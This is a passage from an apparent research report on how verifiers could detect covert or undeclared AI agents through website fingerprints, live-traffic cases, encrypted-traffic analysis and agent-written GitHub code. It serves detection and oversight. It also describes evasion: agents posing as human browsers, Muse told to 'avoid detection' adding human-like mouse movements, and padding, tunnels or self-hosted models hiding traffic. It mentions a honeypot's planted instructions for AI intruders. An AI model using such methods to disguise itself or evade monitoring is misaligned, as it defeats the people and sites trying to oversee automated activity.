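How much an investigator could learn depends on which records the website kept. The table gives the F1 score for each layer alone and for all measured layers combined. The studies sorted visits into different numbers of classes, so comparisons are safest within a column.

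| Layer | Wang and colleagues | Kang and colleagues | Fayolle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | – | – | 0.54 |
| Request timing | – | 0.85 | – |
| TLS handshake | – | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| HTTP headers | – | 0.79 | – |
| Browser properties | 0.82 | – | 0.93 |
| Behavior | 0.9994 | 1.00 (without crawlers) | – |
| All measured layers | 1.00 | 1.00 (without crawlers) | 0.993 |

A site captures the two most informative layers of evidence only if it runs extra code during the visit, so a verifier who asks for last year's logs may get only the weaker layers.

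All the scores in the table are also for closed-set identification, where every visitor belongs to a class the classifier already knows. An undeclared agent built in-house would be a new class, and FP-Agent would have to label it as a known product or as a person. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that FP-Agent isn't designed to recognize an agent as new. They hope the differences between agents and people also hold for agents they haven't tested, and the jumping pointers make that plausible.

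Only Lugoloobi and colleagues tried open-set identification, in which the classifier can also output "none of these". They left each model out of the training data in turn and measured how well the classifier separated it from the models it was trained on, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most models scored above 0.6, and GPT-5.4 reached 0.84 on one task. Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest to identify when it was in the training data, scored as low as 0.38. These results are weak, though this is probably the most important experiment for a verifier.

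The human comparison groups are small and unusual. Wang and colleagues' undergraduates took part for extra credit, and older people or users of assistive technology may type and move the pointer differently. Software that reads a page aloud or fills in forms might well produce some of the same signs as an agent. Kang and colleagues recorded all their human visits on one laptop to protect participants' privacy, so their handshake and header scores for people may partly reflect that laptop. When they removed the features most likely to reveal the machine, the F1 for recognizing people from the handshake fell from 0.97 to 0.84, but behavior still separated everyone perfectly.

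The mix of visitors was also artificial. Wang and colleagues had about 13 agent recordings for every human one. The human samples in these studies are also too small to measure a low false-alarm rate. A detector that makes no mistakes on *n* independent human visits could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. That limit is 10% for MARK's 30 people and nearly 3% for the roughly 109 human recordings in FP-Agent's test set. FP-Agent's limit may be higher because each student contributed several recordings. On the hypothetical platform with 10 million accounts, 90% precision required a false-alarm rate of about 0.001%. Demonstrating that rate would take around 300,000 independent human visits without a mistake.

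Wang and colleagues also ran their agents as ordinary users would, without trying to hide them, and Kang and colleagues left for future work any tests against an operator trying to imitate people. Fayolle and colleagues did test some products' built-in modes for hiding automation, and found that these often made an agent more conspicuous by introducing contradictions. This is encouraging for detection, but it covers only a few products in early 2026, and a well-funded program might hide its agents better.

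Fingerprints change as developers update their software, even when no one is trying to hide the agent. Wang and colleagues recorded Skyvern typing short texts key by key, while Kang and colleagues recorded almost no key presses from it, presumably because of a different version or setup. ChatGPT Agent's browser properties changed during Wang and colleagues' experiment. In one of Lugoloobi and colleagues' tests, giving the agents new instructions cut the classifier's F1 score from 0.92 to 0.44, and retraining on fresh recordings raised it to 0.96. Researchers can make such recordings because they can run the agents themselves, but a verifier looking for a secret in-house agent usually wouldn't have any unless an insider or an earlier investigation had supplied them.

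## Undeclared agents observed in live web traffic

Website operators and security companies have noticed several undeclared agents on live sites. The visitors' behavior was often enough to show that the traffic was automated, but linking it to a particular company required other evidence, such as a product's launch date or visits to a test page that only one company's software had a reason to load.

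### How much agent traffic there is

Almost every count of undeclared agents comes from a company that sells bot detection or traffic analytics. These companies see a lot of traffic, but they benefit when customers worry about bots, and each has data only from the sites it serves.

DataDome, which sells bot protection, counted nearly 25 billion AI agent requests in the third quarter of 2026, up 41.5% on the previous quarter, according to Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*. Two Meta crawlers made half of them. Crawlers like these fetch pages in bulk and are scripted bots unless a model chooses their steps. What DataDome calls agentic browsers are closer to the products a verifier would care about. They made 12.5 million requests in August and 58.2 million in September, which is about 0.7% of September's total if the quarter's requests were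 spread evenly across its three months.

*The Agentic Web Index* from Known Agents, which sells traffic analytics, gives a similar picture for more than 5,000 websites. In a 90-day period before Muse's launch, bots made 35% of visits, and 28% of the bot traffic was related to AI. Agents that use a browser to do a person's tasks have their own category, but it isn't among the 15 busiest, which together cover about 99.9% of the activity. SiliconANGLE (2026) puts "agents" at 68.6% of web traffic from North America, but it uses the word interchangeably with "bots". Its figures come from Cloudflare, which also sells detection.

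Counts that rely on agents' names miss any agent that presents itself as an ordinary browser. Search Engine Journal's *What Personal AI Agents Like Meta Muse And OpenAI Dots Mean* predicts that website analytics will record most such visits as the customer's own. If the agent buys through a direct connection to the shop's systems, the sale appears only in the order records. Lee and Elmore report in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* that behavior on Cloudflare's network often shifts from person to agent and back within one session, but they give no figure for how often.

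Vendors also cannot count agents they do not recognize. In April 2026, four products generated about 95% of the agent traffic that HUMAN Security, another detection company, attributed to named operators. That traffic would exclude any in-house agent HUMAN had not identified, so the 95% figure is not evidence that such agents are rare.

### A synchronized browser update at a telecom carrier

Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (November 2026) describes a case from Cequence, a company that sells bot and agent detection. In September, one day after a big consumer platform released a personal agent, a large telecom carrier's websites began to receive automated visits from a new source. These grew from roughly 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000 within three weeks.

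The visitors signed in, completed multi-factor authentication, reviewed bills, checked whether phones were eligible for trade-in, and added devices to shopping carts. All of them identified themselves as ordinary desktop browsers. Cequence's system scored more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but not malicious, and the carrier let the traffic continue while monitoring it.

When a new browser version came out, the carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt it, but the suspicious traffic went from almost no use of it to around 98% in about 48 hours.

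Ordinary customers update at different times, because each computer checks for updates on its own schedule and many people put off restarting the browser. Even if half of the customers had updated after two days, the chance that at least 98 of 100 visits from separate, independently managed computers would show the new version is about 4 in 10²⁷. The matching versions therefore almost certainly had a common cause, and the simplest one is that a single party maintained all the browsers and updated them together.

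The update is good evidence that that party controlled the software, but weaker evidence that it directed the agents. A company that rents out cloud browsers would also update its whole fleet at once, and hundreds of unrelated customers would then seem to act together. An employer that manages its staff's laptops could produce the same pattern on a smaller scale.

The timing fits a newly launched consumer agent well. The traffic began the day after the launch, which could be a coincidence because many bots start on any given day, but it then grew for three weeks, as it would while people signed up. The multi-factor authentication also fits, since customers can approve an agent's logins. Meta's Muse, which launched on September 8, matches the description, but Help Net Security names neither the agent nor the carrier and doesn't mention any confirmation from the agent's maker.

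A covert program has no public launch date to compare traffic against, and it could easily stagger its updates. A verifier might use other events instead. If a suspected data center lost power for six hours, for instance, the verifier could look for streams of traffic that stopped and resumed at the same times.

### Attackers using agents' names

Attackers also commonly pose as legitimate AI agents. Over one week in October, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a widely used consumer agent. According to Help Net Security, every visit went to the sign-in page and returned errors. Attackers were trying stolen usernames and passwords in bulk. The fake agent made about one and a half times as many visits as all the genuine agents that Cequence counted across five industries that week.

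An investigator who trusted the name would have blamed the wrong company. However, the behavior fits a scripted bot, since an agent shopping for a customer would visit other pages and would normally sign in successfully.

Other counts suggest that the marketplace wasn't an isolated case. In January and February 2026, DataDome found 16.4 million requests that falsely used the name of Meta's main AI crawler and 7.9 million that falsely used the name of ChatGPT's page fetcher, according to TechIntelPro's *DataDome report finds most organizations flying blind*. Between May and November, Cequence blocked 37,917 visits by bots that used agents' names while searching for passwords, keys and configuration files. Such searches made up 63% of the visits under the names of Perplexity's agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bots Hide Behind AI Agent Names to Hunt for Secrets*. Cequence cautioned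 that this doesn't implicate Perplexity, because any bot can use the name.

These cases make it easier for a covert program to hide. It could identify itself as a popular agent and pass as one of that product's many users, at least on sites that don't check signatures or network addresses.

### Meta's Muse

Muse, Meta's personal agent, can fill in forms, book travel and shop. According to *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026), each user's Muse runs its own browser on its own virtual machine, a software-based computer in the cloud. DataDome recorded 29.1 million requests from Muse between September 22 and October 3, and 99.3% of a sample came from cloud infrastructure. Many older bot filters rate home internet addresses as safer than data center addresses, so a cloud address is a useful sign of automation, but it doesn't distinguish Muse from other agents running in the cloud.

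Fingerprint, which sells visitor identification, claims in *How to Detect Meta's Muse AI Agent Traffic* that Muse presents no verifiable identity, alters its browser fingerprint and suppresses the flags that normally reveal automation. Fingerprint's product can still label a visitor as Muse with high confidence based on its features, but it lists the visitor's identity as "unknown" because there is no proof from Meta.

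A method for detecting an agent may not work for long. In October, Fullstory gave its customers a way to detect Muse, and around October 16 the number of visits it caught dropped sharply. Fullstory concluded that Muse had changed its behavior to avoid detection, but a routine software update could have had the same effect, and Fullstory didn't publish the features that changed. It rebuilt its detector within hours, using sessions it had already recorded. It has since stopped sharing its methods, which is understandable if publication helps agents hide, but makes its claims harder for outsiders to check.

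One of Fullstory's engineers also told Muse to browse his website like a human and avoid detection. Muse added curved mouse movements and pauses, and passed several simple tests for telling people from agents. Jumping pointers were among the clearest signs of an agent in the laboratory studies, but a plain instruction could remove them here. This evidence comes from only one engineer on one site.

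Meta told users in an engineering post on launch day that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity" to websites, according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*. Meta's consumer announcement left this out, according to Search Engine Journal's *Meta Published 2 Documents About Muse And Only One Mentions Attacks*. A month later, Meta backed the Personal Agent Protocol, under which agents identify themselves to businesses.

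Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse on September 20, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaints that Meta never told it Muse would access the store, that Muse doesn't identify itself, and that Muse seems to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that it keeps credentials in secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. Neither side has offered independent evidence about how Muse handles credentials. Amazon also has a commercial interest in the dispute, because it runs its own shopping agent and sells ads shown to people who browse its pages.

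Amazon hasn't explained how it recognized Muse. Amazon could have signed up for Muse, sent it to the store and recorded what it looked like.

Operators' records may also become less useful to investigators. Meta plans a version of Muse's virtual machine encrypted with a key only the user holds, so that Meta can't read the data or conversations inside. Meta could then probably tell an investigator which customer had a given machine, but not what the agent did on it.

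### Cloudflare's planted pages

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of crawling websites under a false identity. To test Perplexity without having to recognize its software in advance, Cloudflare registered new domains that no search engine had indexed and that were hard to discover. It gave each one a robots.txt file telling all bots to stay away. When Cloudflare then asked Perplexity's service about these domains, the service answered with details from their pages.

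Almost nobody else knew the test pages existed, so Cloudflare could tie the requests in its logs to the questions it had just asked. When it blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, it saw requests labeled as coming from an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac, sent from network addresses outside Perplexity's published list. When Cloudflare blocked those too, Perplexity's answers became vaguer. In the same test, ChatGPT read the robots.txt file and stopped.

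Cloudflare then looked for the same fingerprint elsewhere and reported 3 to 6 million undeclared requests a day across tens of thousands of domains. Perplexity replied that it fetches pages because users ask questions, which it considers different from crawling. It also said that Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from Browserbase, which rents out remote browsers, for Perplexity's own, and that it used Browserbase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. That would be at most 1.5% of the traffic Cloudflare attributed to Perplexity.

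Perplexity's objection is much stronger against the daily total than against the test. If Browserbase's other customers had the same fingerprint, Cloudflare could have counted their requests by mistake, and outsiders would need records from one of the three companies to find out. But shared infrastructure wouldn't explain why Perplexity's answers included text from pages that Cloudflare had just created. Cloudflare sells bot protection, which is a reason to repeat the test, and doing so would take little effort.

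The method requires the verifier to see what the suspect does with the planted material. Anyone can question Perplexity's public service, but a secret agent program may publish nothing. A verifier could try giving each suspected organization documents that contain a different unlisted web address, then watching which addresses receive visits. A visit would implicate whoever received that document, though the visitor could be a curious employee rather than an agent.

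### Amazon against Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over its AI browser, Comet, alleging that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user to get past technical barriers. In March 2026 a federal judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026).

The appeal depended on who was accessing Amazon. Comet runs on the shopper's computer. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the store, according to the ruling quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). Amazon's servers therefore receive a connection from a customer's home, while the traffic that shows a model is involved passes between the customer's computer and Perplexity.

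On August 4, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the injunction. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court found that Amazon was unlikely to win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, because the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers. The court left open whether Perplexity might control the assistant in a way that amounts to entering Amazon's servers itself. On September 10, it declined to rehear the case.

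Amazon amended its complaint on September 21, alleging that server evidence contradicted something Perplexity had told the appeals court. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that on December 1 a judge dismissed parts of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. The case is still undecided.

Amazon knew that Comet was Perplexity's product, and the dispute was about which party was legally responsible for its visits. In a covert program, the organization would usually be both the user and the operator, so legal responsibility would be simpler to assign, but an investigator would first have to identify the organization.

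### Palisade Research's honeypot

Reworr and Volkov of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, began looking for AI-run attacks in 2024. They set up a server that imitated a poorly secured computer and planted instructions in the text it sent to intruders. A scripted bot would ignore these instructions, but a language model might obey them. To tell models from people, the researchers timed the responses, since a model can read an instruction and reply in under about 1.5 seconds, faster than a person could type.

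In about three months the server logged 8,130,731 attacks, of which eight possibly involved AI agents. By April 2025, MIT Technology Review reported more than 11 million access attempts and still eight possible agents. Two of these passed both tests by following the instruction and responding quickly enough. The other six followed the instruction but took too long, so they could have been slow models or curious people.

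The early measurement of one possible agent per million attacks was useful, but it's too old to serve as an estimate for late 2026. It was probably too low even then, since the trap would miss any agent that ignored the planted instructions. Developers have since trained models to resist such instructions, so the same trap would probably miss more agents now.

Judging by their network addresses, the two confirmed agents seemed to come from Hong Kong and Singapore. Attackers often work through rented or hijacked machines, so the operators may have been elsewhere. Palisade didn't identify who ran either agent and, unlike Cloudflare, had no suspect whose product it could test.

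## What encrypted network traffic reveals about agents

A website can record only the visits it receives, but the networks that carry an agent's traffic can observe all its outside connections, including the one to its model if another company hosts the model. Encryption hides the content of this traffic, but researchers have shown that what remains visible can be enough to identify a particular agent, model or kind of task. In all their experiments, however, they already knew that the traffic came from a language model or an agent, which a verifier would have to establish first.

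### What encryption leaves visible

Data crosses the internet in packets. Encryption scrambles their contents, but each packet must show its source and destination addresses so the network can deliver it. An observer can also record each packet's size, direction and timing. Consecutive packets going the same way form a burst. The website's name often travels unencrypted at the start of a connection, as do the handshake details that websites use for fingerprinting. A newer standard called Encrypted Client Hello hides the name.

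Packet sizes can reveal some of the text in a chatbot's encrypted replies, because a chatbot usually sends each reply one token at a time as the model generates it. A token is typically a word or part of one. In an example from *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a trained decoder might recover "Sure, there is a" from packets of sizes 6, 6, 3 and 2. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) reports that an attack by Weiss and colleagues used this leak to reconstruct 27% of assistants' responses and infer the topic of 53%. Major providers have since started grouping tokens together and padding packets to standard sizes, which Zhang and colleagues consider largely effective against this kind of reconstruction.

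Whisper Leak, an attack that McDonald and Or published in 2025, tries to infer the topic of a prompt, but nothing else, from packet sizes and timing. Canale and Soulis report that it covers 28 models. To use it, a verifier would have to be somewhere between the user and the provider and know which connection to watch. The topic alone wouldn't show whether the user was a person or an agent.

### The rhythm of model calls and tools

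At each step, an agent sends a model its task and the results so far, waits for the model to choose an action, and carries it out. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded the network traffic while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, answered a question using a DeepSeek model. A burst of traffic appeared near the start of each step. When the agent searched the web, most of the traffic went to the model's servers, because Claude Code leaves the searching to them. When it opened a page, the recording also contained a look-up of the site's address and a download from the site.

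Other tools have their own patterns. In the recordings by Zhang and colleagues, an agent making an image sent a short text description, paused, then sent a large burst of data. Traffic from ordinary text conversation was much more even.

A person chatting with a model also produces alternating requests and replies, but normally pauses to read and type before sending the next request. An agent can send its next request as soon as a tool finishes. A script that calls a model in a fixed loop can do the same, so this timing is better evidence of automation than of a model choosing the actions.

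### Identifying the agent, the model and the task

AgentPrint, a system built by Zhang and colleagues, identifies which of 50 popular GPTs (customized versions of ChatGPT) a person is using. The researchers wrote 150 prompts for each GPT and had an automated browser submit them from rented machines in Singapore. The observer is assumed to be on the user's local network or along the route to OpenAI, as an internet provider or a censor would be. AgentPrint divides each traffic recording into 1,800 time slices and counts the packets and bytes sent in each direction during each slice. It reached an F1 score of 0.866 when every GPT was one of the 50, and 0.848 when some weren't.

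Those scores come from what the paper calls mixed traffic, which adds to the ChatGPT connection only the files that the browser loaded from other sites and the links that it followed during the same conversation. With the ChatGPT connection alone, F1 was 0.824 and 0.812. The experiment didn't include unrelated browsing, and it assumed that the user talked to one agent at a time. It also used only 428 recordings of unfamiliar GPTs against 7,311 of the 50 familiar ones, although on a real network unfamiliar traffic would be far more common than familiar traffic.

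AgentPrint used traffic from people's conversations with agents, not traffic between agents and other services, because the GPTs' tools ran on OpenAI's servers. An organization running secret agents would probably keep those conversations on its internal network, out of an outside observer's view.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tried to identify the model instead. They sent 60 prompts to each of ten open models 100 times, for 60,000 interactions. The classifier's headline balanced accuracy, the average share of each model's traffic it labeled correctly, was 97.7%. Accuracy was lower in the detailed tests on ten models, at 95.7% in one setup and 93.2% in another. With 20 models, it was still 92.2%.

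Burst features alone gave 94.2%, nearly as good as all 168 features together. The classifier could even separate two models built on the same base model, Qwen3-14B, so the fingerprint belongs to the whole deployed system and can change with further training. Adding extra instructions around the prompts reduced accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%.

Although the paper's title refers to cloud services, the researchers ran downloaded models on their own server. They recorded traffic at the client's network connection and describe no background traffic. Delays on a real internet route might blur some of the timing.

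The same paper covers teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, including bargaining, bug fixing and contract analysis. A classifier identified the kind of task with a balanced accuracy of about 85% to 86%, compared with 10% for random guessing. With traffic from only one agent, accuracy was 66.5% or 78%, depending on how the team was organized. But when the researchers trained the classifier on one form of organization and tested it on the other, accuracy dropped from 83% to 52%.

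The observer in these team experiments was on the loopback interface, which carries traffic between programs on the same machine. An internet provider would see this traffic only if the model ran somewhere else. The abstract gives 2,838 team runs, while the methods section gives 3,970 with valid recordings. The abstract reports 76.7% accuracy for recognizing a prompt's category, but the highest figure in the detailed results is 67.4%. I put more weight on the detailed results.

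### Spotting misuse among coding agents

The agents in Li and colleagues' ANT dataset are closer to those a verifier would care about. The dataset contains 3,114 runs by three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, on 20 tasks. The researchers recorded each run on the agent's own machine, inside a separate virtual network that kept out other traffic. They also masked the network addresses, so the classifiers had to rely on traffic patterns.

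They then tested 13 existing methods on whether a run was cyber misuse, such as attacking a website or writing malicious code. All 13 were more than 90% accurate, but a program that labeled every run harmless would have scored 90.4%, because the test set had 189 harmless runs and 20 malicious ones. One method got exactly that score while catching three of the 20 malicious runs.

A better method, Deep Fingerprinting, detected 17 malicious runs and wrongly flagged two harmless ones. At those error rates, if one run in 1,000 were malicious, about 7% of the runs it flagged would be malicious. Several other methods raised no false alarms, but they detected only four to six of the malicious runs. With 189 harmless runs tested, their false-alarm rates could still be above 1%.

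Four of the methods caught nearly all the attacks on websites but none of the runs in which agents wrote malicious code or tried to escape a sandbox. This makes sense because scanning a website sends distinctive traffic across the network, while writing malware looks much like writing any other program. AI research by a covert program would presumably be hard to recognize for the same reason.

### Agents that run beside their own model

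An agent with its own model can keep its model calls on one machine or inside one building. Outsiders then see only the traffic from tools that reach the internet. If an agent read three pages of online documentation and then spent 40 minutes writing and testing code, its internet provider would see three short downloads and no traffic from the rest of the work.

Li and colleagues approximated a program that hosts its own model by removing the model calls from their recordings. They then retrained eight methods to sort runs into five kinds of activity, such as coding or answering general questions. Average accuracy fell by 4.3 percentage points compared with the full traffic, and individual methods scored between 39% and 63%. Always guessing the most common activity would score about a third. Using only the model calls raised average accuracy by 5.6 points over the full traffic, so a program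 that hosts its own model hides the most informative part of its traffic.

The remaining tool traffic carries some information, but the test made the information unusually easy to use because the researchers knew that an agent had produced each recording and when each run started and stopped. A real laboratory's outgoing traffic would also include staff browsing, software updates and traffic from ordinary servers, and hundreds of agents might share one address.

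### Four places to watch from

What an observer can learn depends heavily on which links it can reach.

| Observer | What it can see | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Company network | Connections that the company's machines make through it, often with the names of the services | Laptops used elsewhere; which program opened a connection |
| Internet provider | Addresses, times and sizes for a customer's outside traffic | Everything that stays inside the customer's building |
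| Cloud host | Traffic to and from rented machines, possibly also between them, and who pays for them | Most activity inside a single machine; anything the customer runs elsewhere |
| National monitor | Traffic from many organizations on the links it taps | Traffic that never crosses those links |

A company's agents are most visible from its own network, but if the company is the suspect, its logs aren't an external footprint. A cloud host may be the most useful outside observer. If a customer runs its model on one rented machine and its agents on another, the host might be able to see the traffic between them, and it knows whose account pays for both. This wouldn't help against a large AI developer with its own data centers.

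A national monitor could compare many organizations, but it would face the worst base rates. It might also struggle to store enough detail. All the experiments used the size and timing of individual packets, whereas a carrier's ordinary records may only summarize each connection. A verifier using these methods would probably have to choose a connection in advance and record its packets, since it couldn't recover them from old summaries.

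### Looking at the machine instead of the network

Canale and Soulis study employees who run AI agents that their company hasn't approved. A network monitor can detect a connection to a model provider but can't identify the program behind it, so an unapproved script and an approved application that use the same provider look alike. Software installed on the employee's computer can identify the program and detect whether it also runs commands.

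Even there, behavior alone isn't enough to identify an agent. Canale and Soulis call two programs "behavioural twins" if they behave the same way but have different identities, such as the name of the software or of the remote service. For instance, one script might poll a model and run commands, while its twin does the same with an ordinary data service. A detector that uses only behavior must give both the same answer, so it either misses the agent or flags the innocent script.

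This is a matter of definition, and its practical importance depends on how common near-twins are. Canale and Soulis argue that they are very common on developers' computers, because installing a software package also involves downloading data and running commands. They concede that a richer detector could use the timing of a model's replies, or how soon a command follows a reply, but leave that for future work.

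Agent Detector checks behavior and also uses a catalog of 39 AI tools and 184 entries for model services and related sites. Its developers tested it on one Windows computer with 12 synthetic agents, three AI components and nine harmless workloads, and repeated the test five times. Two rules based only on behavior flagged every harmless workload that mimicked an agent. Agent Detector flagged none of these and detected every agent in most of the runs.

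When a provider shares its delivery network with unrelated services, Agent Detector can identify the provider only for the one to five minutes that the computer remembers the name it looked up. It detected an intermittently active agent in about one scan in three, and it missed agents running inside a Linux environment on the same computer. Canale and Soulis say that their bench is too small to rank detectors.

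An endpoint tool can detect a local model because it can monitor connections between programs on the same machine. Agent Detector recognizes several common programs for running models locally, but a secret in-house system might not match anything in its catalog. The design also assumes that the computer's administrator isn't trying to evade it, and in a covert program the administrators may be the ones hiding the agents. This kind of evidence would therefore be much more useful to an inspector with access to the machines than to an outside observer.

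### Padding and tunnels

An operator can make traffic less informative by adding padding, sending data in batches or inserting dummy packets, all of which use extra bandwidth or add delay. Pouryousef and colleagues found that hiding sizes alone wouldn't be enough against their classifier. After they removed every feature based on packet size or data volume, it still identified a team's task with 54% to 59% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. They conclude that a defense has to reshape the traffic as a whole.

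A consumer chatbot can't delay its replies much without annoying customers. A covert program doing research overnight could probably tolerate longer delays, so it may be able to use these defenses more heavily than commercial products can.

Tunnels, such as virtual private networks, wrap many connections inside one, so the internet provider can see data going to the tunnel's operator but not its final destination. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier research could often still identify the websites visited through a tunnel from traffic patterns. However, Pouryousef and colleagues point out that laboratory results on website fingerprinting may not carry over to real networks. Identifying websites would be harder if many agents shared a tunnel, which none of these studies tested. Tunnel use is also weak evidence of a secret program, since companies routinely use tunnels to protect ordinary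 work.

### The privacy cost of wide monitoring

The methods that might expose a covert agent also threaten the privacy of ordinary users. Zhang and colleagues studied whether the agents a person uses would reveal their occupation. They asked 49 people which agents they would use at work, then simulated the mistakes AgentPrint would make in recognizing those agents. The correct occupational group, out of 12, was among the top three guesses 69% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The 69% figure is a projection, because the researchers did not monitor the participants' traffic.

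Some inferences would be more sensitive. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to assess 12,432 GPTs. It classified 110 as GPTs whose use alone would directly reveal something about a person's health, and 159 as GPTs whose use would reveal a person's religion. A monitor that searched an entire country's traffic for covert agents would also collect the data needed to make these inferences about everyone else.

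Canale and Soulis object to traffic analysis as a workplace tool partly because inferring topics comes close to reading content. Their own tool doesn't read content, and it shows employees a notice when it finds an agent. A verifier could hardly notify a suspected covert program, but it could record only the connections of a named facility after a tip or an inspection raised suspicion. That would expose far fewer people and reduce false alarms by raising the base rate of covert agents in the monitored traffic.

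## Agent-written code on public repositories

Public code repositories keep a dated history that anyone can search years later, so an investigator doesn't have to start recording in advance, as they would for encrypted traffic, or ask a company for its logs. Coding agents write a lot of public code, and many sign it. Researchers have measured how well a detector can recognize agents' code without the signatures, using a realistic mix of agent and human code.

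### Commits, pull requests and signatures

A repository holds a project's files and their past versions. Programmers change the files in steps called commits, each of which stores the changed lines, a time, the author's name and email address, and a message describing the change. The programmer's own software fills in the name and address, so a commit can carry any name. To offer changes to someone else's project, a programmer usually opens a pull request, a proposal with a title and description that the project's maintainers can discuss, accept or reject.

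Agents leave their names in several places. Some have a bot account, such as the one Devin uses to open pull requests. Others put their changes on a branch, a separate line of work, whose name starts with the product's name. Claude Code adds a trailer, "Co-Authored-By: Claude", to the end of the commit message.

Which traces an agent leaves depends partly on how people use it. A maintainer can assign a bug report to GitHub Copilot's agent, which writes the fix and opens the pull request itself, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). Claude Code works under the developer's own account, so without the co-author trailer its commits look like the developer's.

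The commit trailers that credit agents are optional. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude Code lets users replace its trailer with any text, and that Cursor lets users and administrators turn its trailer off. Microsoft changed the default for crediting Copilot in its code editor in three consecutive releases. A fall in commits with trailers could therefore result from a new default setting, even if people use agents as much as before.

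### How AIDev labels agents

Most research on agent-written code starts from AIDev, a dataset of pull requests by coding agents on GitHub. Li, Zhang and Hassan built the first version for *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) by searching GitHub for one signature per agent.

| Agent | Signature AIDev searched for | Pull requests found by June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Branch name starting with "codex/" | 411,621 |
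| Devin | Devin's bot account | 24,893 |
| GitHub Copilot | Branch name starting with "copilot/", plus a check of the account name | 16,531 |
| Cursor | Branch name starting with "cursor/" | 1,981 |
| Claude Code | The "Co-Authored-By: Claude" line | 1,509 |

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) reports that the dataset had grown to 932,791 pull requests from 72,189 developers by August 2025. A subset covers repositories with more than 100 GitHub stars, a measure of popularity, and includes commits and reviewers' comments.

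Every agent in AIDev declared itself in some way, so a detector trained on it learns what declared agents look like. An agent that left no signature is either missing from the dataset or counted as human in the comparison group. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) reports that at least 5% of the 6,618 pull requests AIDev labels as human contain explicit signs of AI authorship, such as a tool's trailer.

### Telling known agents apart

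*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, January 2026) tested whether a classifier could tell which of five AI coding agents had written a pull request. The classifier used 41 features of 33,580 pull requests, including the length of commit messages, the layout of the description and the spread of changes across files, and its F1 score was 97.2%.

That average mostly reflects Codex, Copilot and Devin, which wrote 94% of the pull requests. The classifier rarely missed those three, but it recognized only 57% of Claude Code's 458 pull requests and attributed 137 of the others to Devin. If all five agents counted equally, F1 would be about 0.89. The study included no human pull requests, so it couldn't show whether the method would expose an agent working under a person's account.

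One of its explanations didn't hold up either. The most important feature for recognizing Codex was the share of commit messages with more than one line, and Ghaleb concluded that Codex wrote unusually detailed messages. But in AgenTag, he found that Codex wrote the shortest messages of the five agents. The importance score had shown that the feature separated Codex from the others, but not whether Codex's share was higher or lower. Trailers had also distorted the feature by adding lines to messages. Once Ghaleb removed trailers and similar markers, the share of Copilot's messages with more than one line fell from 55% to 2%.

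### AgenTag and undisclosed authorship

AgenTag trains on both agent and human pull requests, after removing trailers, links to the agent tools, the tools' names and standard template text. On a test with equal numbers of each, it distinguished them with an F1 of 0.89. The F1 was 0.85 when it used only the title and description, and 0.65 when it used only the code.

Pull requests from agents and people might also differ because they come from different projects. Ghaleb checked this by using only the 810 repositories that contained both kinds, and by testing the classifier on repositories it hadn't seen. The classifier still reached an F1 of 0.81 from the title and description.

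Ghaleb also found some evidence that AgenTag recognizes undisclosed agent work. Among the supposedly human pull requests that it rated more than 90% likely to be an agent's, 39% contained an explicit AI marker, compared with 5% of the whole group. AgenTag had no access to the markers, so it must have identified these by their style. The remaining 61% could be undisclosed agent work or the work of people who write like agents, and Ghaleb had no way to tell which.

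The text of a pull request was also a better guide than the code to which agent had written it. The text gave an F1 of 0.89 on a balanced sample, and the code gave 0.59. Four ways of representing the code all did poorly. In studies of human programmers, coding style is usually the main clue to authorship, but coding agents seem to write fairly similar code and describe it differently. Copilot, for instance, opened 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan".

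To test AgenTag on agents missing from its training data, Ghaleb trained it on four agents at a time and measured how well it recognized the fifth as new. The average area under the curve (AUC) was 0.84, ranging from about 0.80 for Claude Code to 0.91 for Devin. AUC is the chance that the detector rates a random pull request from the new agent as more likely to be new than a random one from a known agent, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All the pull requests in this test came from agents, so the result shows only that AgenTag can often distinguish an unknown agent from the four it was trained on, which is easier than distinguishing an unknown agent from a person.

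AgenTag could add a new agent without retraining, using ten labeled pull requests, though F1 averaged over the five agents was then only 0.67. A verifier with an insider's help might obtain ten examples of a covertly deployed agent's work.

Ghaleb acknowledges that a user could probably lower AgenTag's accuracy by telling the agent to write in a plain, human style. That would take one line in a settings file.

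### Precision at the real share of agent commits

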